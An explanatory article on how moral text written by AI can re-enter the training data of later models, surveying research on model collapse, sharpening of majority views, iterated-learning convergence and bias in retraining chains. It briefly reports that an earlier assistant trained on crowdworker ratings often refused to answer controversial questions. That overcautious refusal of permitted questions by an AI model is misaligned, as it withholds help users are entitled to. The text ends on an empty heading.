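# Feedback loops in which moral writing shaped by AI becomes training data for later AI

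## What is the feedback loop between AI and moral writing?

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers train these models on enormous collections of human writing. A good deal of this is moral text, which states, argues or presupposes a view about what is right, wrong, good or bad. Models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude then produce moral text when they answer ethical questions, give personal advice or draft articles. People publish some of that output and absorb some of the views in it, and developers gather new text and judgements from the same people to train the next model.

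This cycle is the feedback loop, and one round of it is a model generation. If a model favours a moral view slightly more than people do, that view may become more common in its successor's training data, and the successor may then favour it even more. The loop could also have very little effect, for example if readers ignore what models write about ethics, or if new human writing far outweighs the models' contribution.

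The worry is older than ChatGPT. In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, catalogued 21 risks. One sentence describes a possible loop in which models perpetuate certain norms, people adopt these norms in their own language, and future training data then contains more of them. They focused on norms that exclude people, and their invented example is a model that defines a family as a man and a woman who marry and have children. They classed the reproduction of such norms as an observed risk, but they offered the loop only as a possibility and gave no data on it.

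### One moral question, once round the loop

Human text that bears on whether eating meat is wrong, for example, includes philosophy papers and vegan blogs, but also many recipes. A recipe for roast lamb implies that eating meat is acceptable without arguing for it. The mix of views in the text also differs from the mix among people, because those who write a lot in places where developers collect text count for more.

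In pretraining, a model predicts each next word in a very large body of such text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the predictions. Nobody instructs the model about meat at this stage, but it still picks up values from the text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains that to continue a text coherently, a model has to draw on the conventions, expectations and values common in the billions of documents and conversations it was trained on, so a morally acceptable continuation is usually much more probable than an antisocial one.

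Suppose that after pretraining, a model gives 60 percent probability to continuations that treat eating meat as acceptable. Software that always selects the most probable continuation will give every reader that answer. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues identified this selection rule as one way the most probable view could become entrenched. Software that draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, will produce the minority view four times in ten. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* notes that models generally do not choose the most probable words, because the text would be too predictable, so the 2021 argument looks too strong as a description of ordinary chatbots. A setting that leans towards likelier words would still favour the majority view.

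A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers use sample answers and ratings to tune it to answer in ways they prefer. In the usual arrangement, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paid worker sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers use tens of thousands of these labels to train a second model, the preference model, to predict which answer a rater would favour. Reinforcement learning, a method of training by reward, then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. If raters like replies about eating meat that set out both sides, the model will learn to write such replies.

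How much of a model's early training survives this tuning matters for the loop, because web text enters mainly at the early stage. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, came close to testing this on the meat question. They had a model write about 3,000 documents that portray concern for animals as sensible practice, then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on them. It scored 77 percent on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40 percent for a copy trained on pro-animal questions and answers. They then gave both models ordinary tuning unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 48 and 42 percent, and after 5,000 both were about 52 percent.

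The documents no longer had an advantage. This doesn't show that their content was lost, because both copies had received some kind of pro-animal training. The documents also contained far more relevant text than the questions and answers did. A model graded the test, and no one has yet checked its grades against those of human experts.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a sharper result in larger models, using an invented task. They trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter of egalitarian rules. They then tuned it on examples in which following the charter and pursuing profit lead to the same choice of ship. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When 2 percent of the tuning examples favoured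 profit, that figure dropped to 13 percent.

A little late tuning can evidently override a lot of early text. But in conversation the two versions of the model endorsed the charter at roughly equal rates. This may matter more than which ship they dispatch, because the feedback loop runs through what models write. Early text also had some effect on clauses that the tuning didn't cover. When Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the tuning examples, earlier training on the charter raised compliance with those clauses from 19 to 53 percent in one model, but only from 26 to 37 percent in another.

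Now suppose someone asks the finished model whether eating meat is wrong. The reply gives weight to animal suffering, mentions culture and cost, and suggests eating less meat as a reasonable middle course. She asks for a blog post making these points, rewrites the opening, cuts one argument and publishes it under her own name. Her post is AI-influenced text, because a person approved it after using a model's draft. If a website published the model's reply unchanged, that would be synthetic text, meaning text that a model wrote, whether it reaches training data accidentally or deliberately. If a neighbour wrote a post and no model had shaped its wording or the neighbour's views, that would be fresh human text. A web crawler, a program that copies public pages in bulk, may collect all three kinds of text for the next round of pretraining.

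### Three routes back into training

The blog post returns to training data through the open web, where developers collect pages without knowing who or what wrote them. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), nearly 25 percent of sampled webpages contained AI-generated text by August 2026. Repeated training on model output can lead to model collapse, in which models lose rare content and their output eventually gets worse. But people often influence which text reaches the next model by this route. The blogger cut an argument she disliked, and readers will share some posts and ignore others. Their choices might correct a model's leanings or reinforce them.

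Developers also train models on model-written moral text on purpose, and constitutional training is the clearest case. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, wanted an assistant that declines harmful requests and explains its objections, without paying people to label harmful answers. They wrote about ten principles in ordinary language, which they called a constitution. They gave a model already tuned to be helpful prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. They then told it to criticise each answer using one principle and revise it, and repeated this with other principles drawn at random. In one example, the model first recommends an app for hacking into a neighbour's wifi, then revises its answer to call this an invasion of privacy and advise against it. Bai and colleagues tuned a pretrained model on the collected revisions, so moral text like this became training data.

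The method then replaces human judgements of harm as well. The tuned model writes two answers to each prompt, and a model picks the one that better satisfies a principle. These choices train the preference model on harmlessness, while human labels still train it on helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm, which gives developers a good reason to use the method. People still guide the training by choosing the principles, but Bai and colleagues conceded that they had chosen theirs in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work.

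Anthropic has since extended the practice. According to its January 2026 post *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the current constitution to produce conversations, responses and rankings of responses, all of which can help to train future versions of Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Claude's Constitution* that several Claude models gave feedback on drafts of the document and in many cases supplied first-draft text. The constitution prescribes no verdict on eating meat. It lists animal welfare among many values to weigh, along with people's autonomy, so how Claude weighs them depends largely on the training examples.

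Which model writes such examples can matter. Brazilek and Tidmarsh gave three models the same templates and trained systems on the output. The systems' animal-welfare scores ranged from 37 to 47 percent, though Brazilek and Tidmarsh seem to have trained only once on each model's output. Askell and colleagues recognise the wider danger and want Claude to avoid fostering "a homogenization of views", because it talks with so many people at once. This is a statement of intent and is not evidence of whether Claude succeeds.

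The remaining route is through ratings, which can carry a model's influence to later models even if none of its sentences are passed on. A rater who has spent a year reading polite, hedged answers about meat may come to see them as what a good answer looks like. She might then rate such answers highly, and the developer would treat her ratings as fresh evidence of human preference. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) criticize developers for treating preference data as independent of the model. Users make the matching mistake when they treat a model as a neutral third party, although it has learned from people like them, and so count the same opinion twice.

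Direct evidence supports half of this route, that raters' tastes pass into models. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and that an earlier assistant trained on their ratings often refused to answer controversial questions. They did not test whether models had first shaped the raters' tastes.

### Narrowing, hardening and drift

This kind of pressure can change moral opinion in several ways, which writers on the subject often fail to distinguish. Narrowing means that moral views become less varied, because people voice fewer of them or one view takes a larger share. Hardening means that people hold or voice their views more confidently or in more extreme forms. Drift means that the average view moves in some direction. The invented figures below show how opinion on eating meat might stand before any change, and after each kind of change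 on its own. In the average, the four positions count as −2, −1, +1 and +2, from left to right.

| | Certainly acceptable | Probably acceptable | Probably wrong | Certainly wrong | Average | Certain either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 40% | 30% | 10% | −0.3 | 30% |
| Narrowing only | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0% | −0.3 | 10% |
| Hardening only | 40% | 20% | 10% | 30% | −0.3 | 70% |
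| Drift only | 10% | 30% | 40% | 20% | +0.3 | 30% |

Under narrowing, firm condemnation of meat disappears and the most common view grows from 40 to 50 percent, while the average stays the same and fewer people are certain. Under hardening, people become more certain, but the two camps stay at 60 and 40 percent. All four views survive, and the most common view is no larger than before. Under drift, the majority changes sides, but the number of views and the number of people who are certain stay the same.

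A survey that tracked only the average would show no change in the narrowing row, even though a minority position had disappeared. A chatbot that recommended eating less meat to everybody would probably cause narrowing and some drift, whereas one that flattered each user's existing opinion could harden views without narrowing them.

Some researchers worry that the loop could do harm by keeping norms and beliefs from changing. Weidinger and colleagues feared that a model trained on the language of one period would enshrine that period's norms and make them harder to change. Their example was the habit of calling every doctor "he", which speakers have since dropped. Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a state in which a set of ideas, values or beliefs is both dominant and persistent, and their lock-in hypothesis holds that the loop will eventually lock a population into false beliefs. Comparing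 opinion at two dates can show that a view is dominant, but showing that it is persistent requires evidence that it was challenged and did not change.

### The links that evidence has to establish

The loop can alter moral opinion only if several conditions all hold. Models' moral output must differ from the human text they were trained on, by being narrower, more certain or more one-sided. People who write with models or take their advice must carry some of that difference into what they publish, believe or rate highly. Enough of it must then reach the training data of later models, which must learn it and retain it through post-training. Lastly, the difference must persist or grow over successive generations of models. Qiu and colleagues observed in 2025 that existing studies had focused mainly on AI's one-way influence on people, and that much of the evidence came from laboratory tasks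 unlike ordinary use.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how much of each training set comes from the previous model. Suppose that 40 percent of new human text about eating meat condemns it, and that each model condemns it 4 percentage points more often than its own training text did. If a quarter of each training set comes from the previous model, the share of condemning text in the training data rises over the generations and settles at about 41.3 percent, a change hardly anyone would notice. If three quarters comes from the previous model, the share settles at 52 percent, so most of the text now condemns eating meat.

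Both results assume that the human share stays at 40 percent. If human writers instead come to match the mix of views in the previous training set, the condemning share rises by one percentage point each generation until it reaches 100 percent, even in the milder case.

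## Does training on model-written text erase minority views?

A model can lose a minority view in two ways. In sampling loss, the training text happens to contain no example of the view. In sharpening, the model learns the view but produces it less often than the training text did, because it leans towards the most common answer. A larger training set makes sampling loss less likely but does not prevent sharpening.

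### Losing a view by chance

Suppose 5 percent of the people who write about a moral question hold a certain view, and a model is trained on 20 of their texts, drawn at random. Each text has a 95 percent chance of expressing some other view, so the chance that the sample omits the minority view is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. For a sample of 100 texts, the chance is about 0.6 percent. If the view is missing, a model trained only on this sample cannot reproduce it, nor can any later model trained only on that model's output.

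*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that repeating this process matches the model geneticists use to describe how small populations lose rare genes. A view's share stays the same on average from one generation to the next, because chance gains and losses balance out. But the fluctuations add up, and a share that reaches zero stays there. Riis calls the process drift, as geneticists do, although it does not push the average view in any particular direction.

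One way to measure diversity is the probability that two randomly chosen texts express different views. Riis's formula for the size of the fluctuations implies that if each generation consists entirely of n texts drawn from the previous model, expected diversity is multiplied by (1 − 1/n) in each generation. Ten generations would therefore remove about 40 percent of it when n is 20, but about 0.001 percent when n is a million.

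At the scale of the web, chance is very unlikely to erase a view that a noticeable minority holds. But the risk depends on how many independent texts address the particular question, and some moral questions have attracted only a few hundred writers. Arguments for a moral verdict also appear less often than the verdict itself. Riis fitted a simple model of three-word sequences to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction and retrained it on its own output for ten generations. Rare sequences vanished, and the model had to rely on shorter, more generic ones. By the same reasoning, the verdict that eating meat is wrong could survive long after the less familiar arguments for it had disappeared.

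### Losing a view by sharpening

A setting called the temperature controls how strongly chat software favours more likely words. For a choice between two words, a temperature of 0.8 raises the odds to the power 1.25 (1/0.8).

Suppose that human text splits 70 to 30 on a moral question, and that a model's answer comes down to one such choice. The odds in favour of the majority view rise from about 2.33 to 2.88, so the model gives that view 74 percent of the time. If the next model learns only from this output and sharpens it again, the majority's share grows further. The table shows the majority's share of each model's output when every training set after the first includes different amounts of fresh human text, which always splits 70 to 30.

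| | No fresh text | 10% fresh text | 50% fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human text | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Generation 1 | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Generation 2 | 79% | 79% | 77% |
| Generation 3 | 84% | 83% | 78% |
| Generation 4 | 89% | 86% | 79% |
| Generation 5 | 93% | 89% | 79% |
| Long run | 100% | 97% | 80% |

With no fresh text, the minority view's share shrinks toward zero. When half the text is fresh, the training set settles at about 75 percent for the majority view, and the model trained on it gives that view about 80 percent of the time. The minority view cannot vanish in this case, because fresh text alone supplies 15 percentage points of every training set. These numbers are only illustrative, because a real answer involves hundreds of word choices and the true exponent for a moral view could be larger or smaller than 1.25.

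Sharpening also makes a view more likely to disappear by chance. With the same exponent and no fresh text, a view with a 5 percent share falls to 2.5 percent after one generation, 1 percent after two and 0.3 percent after three. The chance that a sample of 100 texts contains no example of it rises from 0.6 percent to 73 percent over those three generations.

The way software selects words is only one source of sharpening. In *FORTIFAI*, Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) argue that models are overconfident about text they have generated themselves. The researchers changed the training procedure to skip any word the model already predicts with very high confidence. They report that models could then train on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic text before deteriorating, which suggests that overconfidence causes part of the damage. Post-training can also sharpen a model's answers.

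### The dispute over model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made the problem widely known. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. For each block of 64 tokens in the training set, the model generated the next 64, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

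In experiments by Shumailov and colleagues, later generations of models wrote more of the text that the first model rated as probable, but they also began to write sequences that it would never have produced. A count of different outputs could therefore stay high while human content disappeared, because new errors would replace it. Performance fell only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round.

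They emphasize sampling in their explanation. They proved that even a perfect learner, if it retrains indefinitely on finite samples of its own output, will eventually produce only one item. Each item's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share, so a view with a 5 percent share would have a 5 percent chance of displacing all the others. But their experiment can't separate the effect of chance from the effect of beam search, the method they used to generate the text. Beam search keeps only the few likeliest continuations at each step, which concentrates the output on what was already likely.

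In the harsher version of their experiment, each new dataset replaced the old one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead studied what happens when new text is added to the old. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they proved that keeping the original human text and adding to it limits how far later models can stray, and they confirmed this in several kinds of model.

Riis's formula helps to explain why accumulation reduces the effect of chance. If a pool starts with 20 texts and each generation adds 20 more, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, so its random fluctuations matter less. The expected loss of diversity over all future generations is about 3 percent, less than the loss from a single round of replacement. Accumulation is less effective against sharpening. In the 70/30 example, the majority reaches 81 percent after five generations instead of 93. If nobody adds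 fresh human text, the majority keeps growing, because the original human text makes up less and less of the pool.

Dohmatob and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result, which they called strong model collapse. They proved that a small fraction of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, however much more data it receives. Later accounts put that fraction at 0.1 percent (*Context Collapse*) or 1 percent (Shabgahi and colleagues). The result concerns a model's overall error, which can stop falling without the model losing any minority view. So although much of the web contains AI text, the result doesn't show that training on it erases those views.

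Much of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. Some definitions count any rise in average error as collapse, while others require the error to grow without limit. Still others are based on shrinking variety or the disappearance of rare content. Alemohammad and colleagues ran an experiment in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same result as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

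Only the definitions about lost variety and lost rare content bear directly on minority views. Schaeffer and colleagues think developers can readily avoid the most dramatic scenarios, in which models become useless, because those scenarios assume that developers throw away all their old data. But they consider the loss of rare content a real threat. This seems right for moral opinion, since a model could remain fluent and accurate but stop producing the views of a few percent of people.

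### How much human text is enough?

A modest supply of human text appears to prevent outright breakdown. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), researchers retrained a language model 50 times on about a million tokens per round. The model's output degenerated when it received no real data but stayed stable with even a modest inflow.

A stable model can still misrepresent the human text. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, prove this for diffusion models, which create images by removing noise step by step. Developers stop the process slightly early for numerical reasons, which leaves a little blur. If half of each training set is fresh, successive models converge on a fixed mixture in which half of the content has been blurred once, a quarter twice, an eighth three times, and so on. The blur degrades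 fine detail much more than broad structure. Language models don't blur text in this way, but sharpening has a similar effect when half the training text is fresh, because the majority view settles permanently above its share among people.

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran the most informative test so far of how different ratios of human to model-written text affect later text models. They ran chains of 20 generations on Twitter posts, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, they tuned a fresh copy of one of four small models on 4,000 texts from a growing pool, then added its output and new human texts to the pool. They measured diversity by how much the generated texts differed in meaning.

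On a large collection of ordinary tweets, diversity and quality hardly changed when one sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. The losses grew at one eighth and one quarter, then levelled off when about half was synthetic. One quarter is close to the share of webpages that contain AI text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, but the comparison is rough because a page may contain only a little AI text and developers filter what they collect.

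The ratio also didn't fully explain the losses. They were small for tweets by US senators and for one of the two Reddit collections, even though the procedure was the same. Across 800 smaller clusters of text, those with a more varied vocabulary tended to lose more, and higher-quality clusters tended to lose less. The properties of text from one site rarely affected what models wrote for another, with only three of 21 statistically significant effects crossing between sites. Moral argument on Reddit might therefore narrow while encyclopedia articles about ethics changed little.

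In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters for one to three rounds. They reported that performance stayed within 3 percent of the baseline when up to 20 percent of the data was synthetic, but fell by 8 to 15 percent when more than 30 percent was. These figures deserve little weight. The paper wrongly describes Shumailov and colleagues' work as a study of image generation, and it claims that one warning sign appears two to three generations before accuracy drops, although its experiments lasted three rounds at most. It also measured success at tasks such as arithmetic and coding, which is weak evidence about the variety of opinion.

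Research on pretraining gives developers performance reasons to keep human text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) reports that a mixture of synthetic and original web text beat synthetic text alone for every type of prompt tested. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one large round of training on synthetic data need not worsen average performance, even though the range of word sequences in the data shrank. Training on synthetic textbooks, however, produced patterns typical of model collapse. A developer who watched only average performance could choose a mixture that works well without noticing what was missing from the data.

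Whether a model collapses also depends on where its synthetic text comes from. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. A model can learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing if the model supplying that text draws only on stable sources. Collapse spreads from models that lack such sources. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) suggests that variety across models can also slow collapse.

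### Forecasting the loss of rare groups

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, try to forecast, without running every round, whether a rare group will survive several rounds of retraining. They measure how a model responds to one round of training on different mixtures, then calculate the effect of six rounds. They count a rare group as lost if its most typical examples fall below half their original share.

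Their main tests used points on a plane, in training sets of only 128 examples. In one setting, the rare group made up 5 percent of the real data, each round included 40 fresh examples, and the researchers added random noise to all the model-made ones. They forecast a 25.6 percent chance of losing the group, and it disappeared in 26.4 percent of runs. Across 42 settings with this type of model, their forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The method also worked reasonably well for eight of nine other types, but it failed for the ninth, with an average error of 16.4 points, because that model's output kept shifting from round to round.

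Nobody can apply these probabilities to moral text, since chance matters far more with 128 examples than with millions. But in a test on small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, even though the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of their original share. Researchers studying moral text could miss the same kind of loss if they only counted how often a model condemned eating meat, because the total might hold steady while vague condemnations replaced firm and distinctive ones.

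### Retraining experiments on political and group bias

Few retraining experiments have tracked opinions of any kind. The closest is another experiment by Kovač and colleagues, who used the senators' tweets to study political lean. They built five collections in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tweets were left-wing and the rest were right-wing. They ran a retraining chain on each collection, and a larger model rated the lean of the tweets that each generation produced.

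Extreme tweets on both sides became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the shares of moderately left-wing and right-wing tweets stayed about the same. Political opinion in the output therefore narrowed toward the center. The tweets remained mostly political, so this shift was not simply due to a change of subject.

The direction of drift depended on the starting point. Chains that began far to the left or right moved towards the middle. A moderately left-wing collection produced output further to the left, and output from a moderately right-wing one ended up on the left. This pattern is consistent with all the chains moving towards the same point, slightly left of centre, perhaps because of the models' own leanings, though Kovač and colleagues did not establish that cause.

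The results from the senators' tweets show that the same retraining procedure can amplify, shrink or reverse a bias, depending on the human text. This complicates the common claim that retraining amplifies bias. Kovač and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who found such amplification when they repeatedly tuned language models and described the models as "increasingly biased media".

Work on gender bias gives a similarly mixed picture. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then retrained it five times, each time only on biographies written by its latest version. To measure bias, they compared how often the model recognised the profession in men's and in women's biographies, then averaged the squared differences across professions. A higher score means a larger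 gap.

The gap was 13.2 after training on human text. When the model completed biographies that began with 30 human-written tokens, the gap reached 20.4 in the fourth round and ended at 19.4. When it wrote whole biographies after seeing three human examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round, then fell back to 13.5. By then, the model's accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80 to 72 percent, and its score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42 to 25 percent. The gap may therefore have narrowed because the model got worse rather than fairer.

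Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before the usual measures show damage. The first round fits this claim, because the gap score rose to about 16 in both versions while general knowledge fell by less than two points. The later rounds fit it less well, because in the version with human openings, the largest jump in bias came after general knowledge had declined considerably. A separate test of whether the model preferred stereotyped sentences showed no clear trend in either version.

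No one seems to have published a comparable experiment on moral opinion. It would retrain models over several generations on text about issues such as meat, abortion or euthanasia, and record which positions and arguments survived. The experiment on senators' tweets comes closest, since political positions often rest on moral ones, but a left–right rating cannot show which moral arguments disappeared. That experiment also used only small models and supervised tuning, so it did not test preference training.

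It also did not include the people who choose what to publish and share. Riis shows mathematically that selection that rewards quality, correctness or novelty can preserve structure that unfiltered reuse would destroy. Software and proofs have fairly clear tests of success, but moral writing has none that everyone accepts. Riis warns that in open-ended prose, selection may just reinforce what editors and audiences already favour.

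## Do later models take on the views of the models they learn from?

In Kovač and colleagues' experiments on senators' tweets, chains that started at either political extreme moved towards the middle, perhaps because of the models' own leanings. Cognitive scientists studying language change had already proved a general result of this kind.

### The convergence theorem

A transmission chain is a series of learners, each learning only from what the previous one produced. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) asked what survives in such a chain. Each of their learners starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing the data. It raises the probability of hypotheses that explain the data well and lowers the rest. It then picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by the revised probabilities, and uses it to produce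 data for the next learner.

Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the chain gets longer, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. If the learners' hypotheses match the prior, they will produce the mix of data that the prior predicts, so the next learners' hypotheses will match the prior too. Any other mix of hypotheses moves towards the prior, because the original data enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner.

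Suppose each text on a moral question either supports or rejects a view, and a model has to estimate the share that support it. The model starts with a Beta(9,1) prior, which has a mean of 90 percent and the same weight as ten texts, nine of them in support. If it reads ten human texts that split evenly, its mean estimate of support is 14 out of 20, or 70 percent. It then writes ten texts, of which seven support the view on average. A second model with the same prior learns from those texts and arrives at 16 out of 20, or 80 percent, and a third arrives at 85 percent. Each generation halves the remaining distance to 90 percent.

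With 100 texts per generation, the prior has less influence on each model, and the first one puts support at only 54 percent. But the next model learns from texts that already reflect that shift, and adds its own. The chain still ends at 90 percent, but takes longer to get there. With 10,000 texts per generation, it would take nearly 700 generations to get halfway there.

The outcome differs if learners always adopt the most likely hypothesis instead of picking one at random. The table shows expected support for the view in each case.

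| | Ten texts, random pick | 100 texts, random pick | Ten texts, likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original human texts | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Generation 1 | 70% | 54% | 72% |
| Generation 2 | 80% | 57% | 85% |
| Generation 3 | 85% | 60% | 91% |
| Generation 10 | 90% | 75% | over 99% |
| Long run | 90% | 90% | 100% |

In the last column, a model will eventually write ten supporting texts in a row by chance. The most likely share for the next model is then 100 percent, and from then on no model writes a dissenting text.

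Griffiths and Kalish found a similar exaggeration in an example with two languages, where learners give one a 60 percent prior probability. Learners who pick at random end up speaking that language 60 percent of the time. If the languages agree in half of all situations and speakers make mistakes 5 percent of the time, learners who choose the likeliest language end up speaking the favoured one about 95 percent of the time. Even a prior of 51 percent would produce the same figure.

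Language models may be closer to this second kind of learner. Griffiths and Kalish point out that gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, can be interpreted as a search for the likeliest hypothesis. But for a language model, a hypothesis covers a range of possible texts, so the likeliest one can still include several moral views.

Convergence on the prior is a form of drift, but it causes narrowing only when the prior is less varied than the text the chain started with. If all the original texts had supported the view, the random-pick chain with ten texts would have introduced dissent, with support falling to 95 percent after one generation and eventually to 90 percent.

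Experiments with people fit the theorem. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish (2007) had each participant learn a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's responses, and over time the responses settled on the relationship people find most natural. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) describes one case in which the first person saw points scattered around a falling line, and nine steps later the points followed a rising one. Griffiths and Kalish expected social norms to change in the same way, but their paper contains no data on norms.

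### Chains of prompts

Researchers can build a transmission chain from language models in two ways. In a chain of prompts, one model's output goes into the next model's prompt, without any retraining. In a chain of training, the output becomes training data and changes the next model's weights. Chains of prompts take much less compute to run, and researchers have used them mainly to identify a model's prior.

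In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran 100 chains of 12 steps on OpenAI's GPT-4. In one task, they told GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips and asked it to imagine 100 more. They used its answer as the coin's new chance of heads, simulated ten flips of that coin, and asked again. The chains started at 30, 50 or 70 percent heads, but most ended close to 0 or 100. Chains of human participants had shown the same pattern. If a model had a similarly shaped prior about how far people agree on a moral question, each chain would approach unanimity, though different chains could end on opposite sides.

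It is less certain that these end points are priors. Zhu and Griffiths tested this on questions about cause and effect by using the end points of the chains to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions. The predictions correlated with the answers at 0.86 in one version of the task and 0.79 in another. Predictions from a flat prior, which treats every possibility as equally likely, correlated at 0.85 and 0.72. The end points evidently reflected something about GPT-4, but in the first version they predicted its answers barely better than the flat prior did.

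A trained model's prior comes largely from the human text it learned from. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, showed this for BERT, an earlier Google model that fills in missing words. They repeatedly blanked out a random word in a sentence and let BERT replace it, until the result no longer depended on the original sentence. In 5,000 of the resulting sentences, the ranking of words by frequency correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in BERT's training text. The sentences also had distortions, such as slightly too many nouns and too few verbs. A chain of prompts about ethics might likewise end near the mix of views in the model's training text, with distortions of its own.

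Post-training can change that end point. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave a human-written text to a model, passed the result to a fresh copy of the same model, and repeated this for 50 steps. They used models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, and 20 starting texts. Every copy in a chain got the same instruction, which was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

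The researchers measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and looked for attractors, meaning values that chains approach from many different starting points. They judged an attractor's strength by how well a property of the first text predicted the same property of the last, with weaker prediction indicating a stronger attractor. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, and looser instructions produced stronger attractors than tighter ones. Further tuning of a model could change the position and strength of its attractors.

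The instructions probably matter for moral text. A model has less freedom when asked to polish an essay on euthanasia than when asked to write a new one inspired by it, so the new essay is likely to end up closer to the model's own leanings. But Perez and colleagues measured tone and style, and two essays can be equally polite and positive but have opposite conclusions. In many cases, the results after 50 steps also differed significantly from those after one, so testing single answers could miss a bias that builds up over a chain.

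### Chains of training

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained models in a chain to test whether iterated learning explains which parts of language disappear in model collapse. They used LLaMA-2 and Mistral, two open models with 7 billion parameters each, and started from 50,000 passages from a public collection of text. In each of ten generations, the latest model wrote continuations of 50,000 short openings, and the researchers fine-tuned a new copy of the original base model on those continuations. Every generation therefore had the same prior, as the theorem requires, and only the text passed from one generation to the next.

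Guo and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the training text. The first kept everything, and the second kept a random 70 percent. The third kept the 70 percent that scored best when a larger model checked each passage for whether a reader could extract facts from it, whether it contradicted itself, and whether it could be summarised faithfully. They mainly measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures.

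| | Start | Peak | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | not given | 0.33 |
| Best 70% | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Unfiltered, artificially regular starting text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |

These figures are for LLaMA-2, and Mistral gave similar results. The two unfiltered chains started far apart and ended close together, which is what we would expect if the base model's prior was taking over. When the researchers cut the number of passages to 5,000, the peak came after one or two generations instead of three, which fits the theorem's prediction that change is faster with less data.

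But the structure measure rose before it fell, so the chains did not move steadily towards an end point. Ten generations may also be too few to show where they would have stopped. The sampling settings favoured likely words, so sharpening probably contributed too. Guo and colleagues describe the link to Griffiths and Kalish's theorem as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

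In the unfiltered chain, the rarest quarter of constructions kept 32 percent of their original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88 percent. Constructions that depend on context and purpose, including rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic grammatical patterns. Guo and colleagues did not measure whether positions disappeared, but moral writers often rely on rhetorical questions ("Would you eat your dog?"), so moral argument might become less varied in style before any position is lost.

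The quality filter prevented much of the damage. Irregular verb forms declined by 15 percent, compared with 43 percent without a filter. But the filtered text ended up more consistent in structure than human writing, which scores 0.43, so the filter changed the text as well as preserving some of its features. The filter also relied on questions that have correct answers. A model that graded moral essays might reward views like its own, which would speed up convergence.

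### Traits that pass through unrelated text

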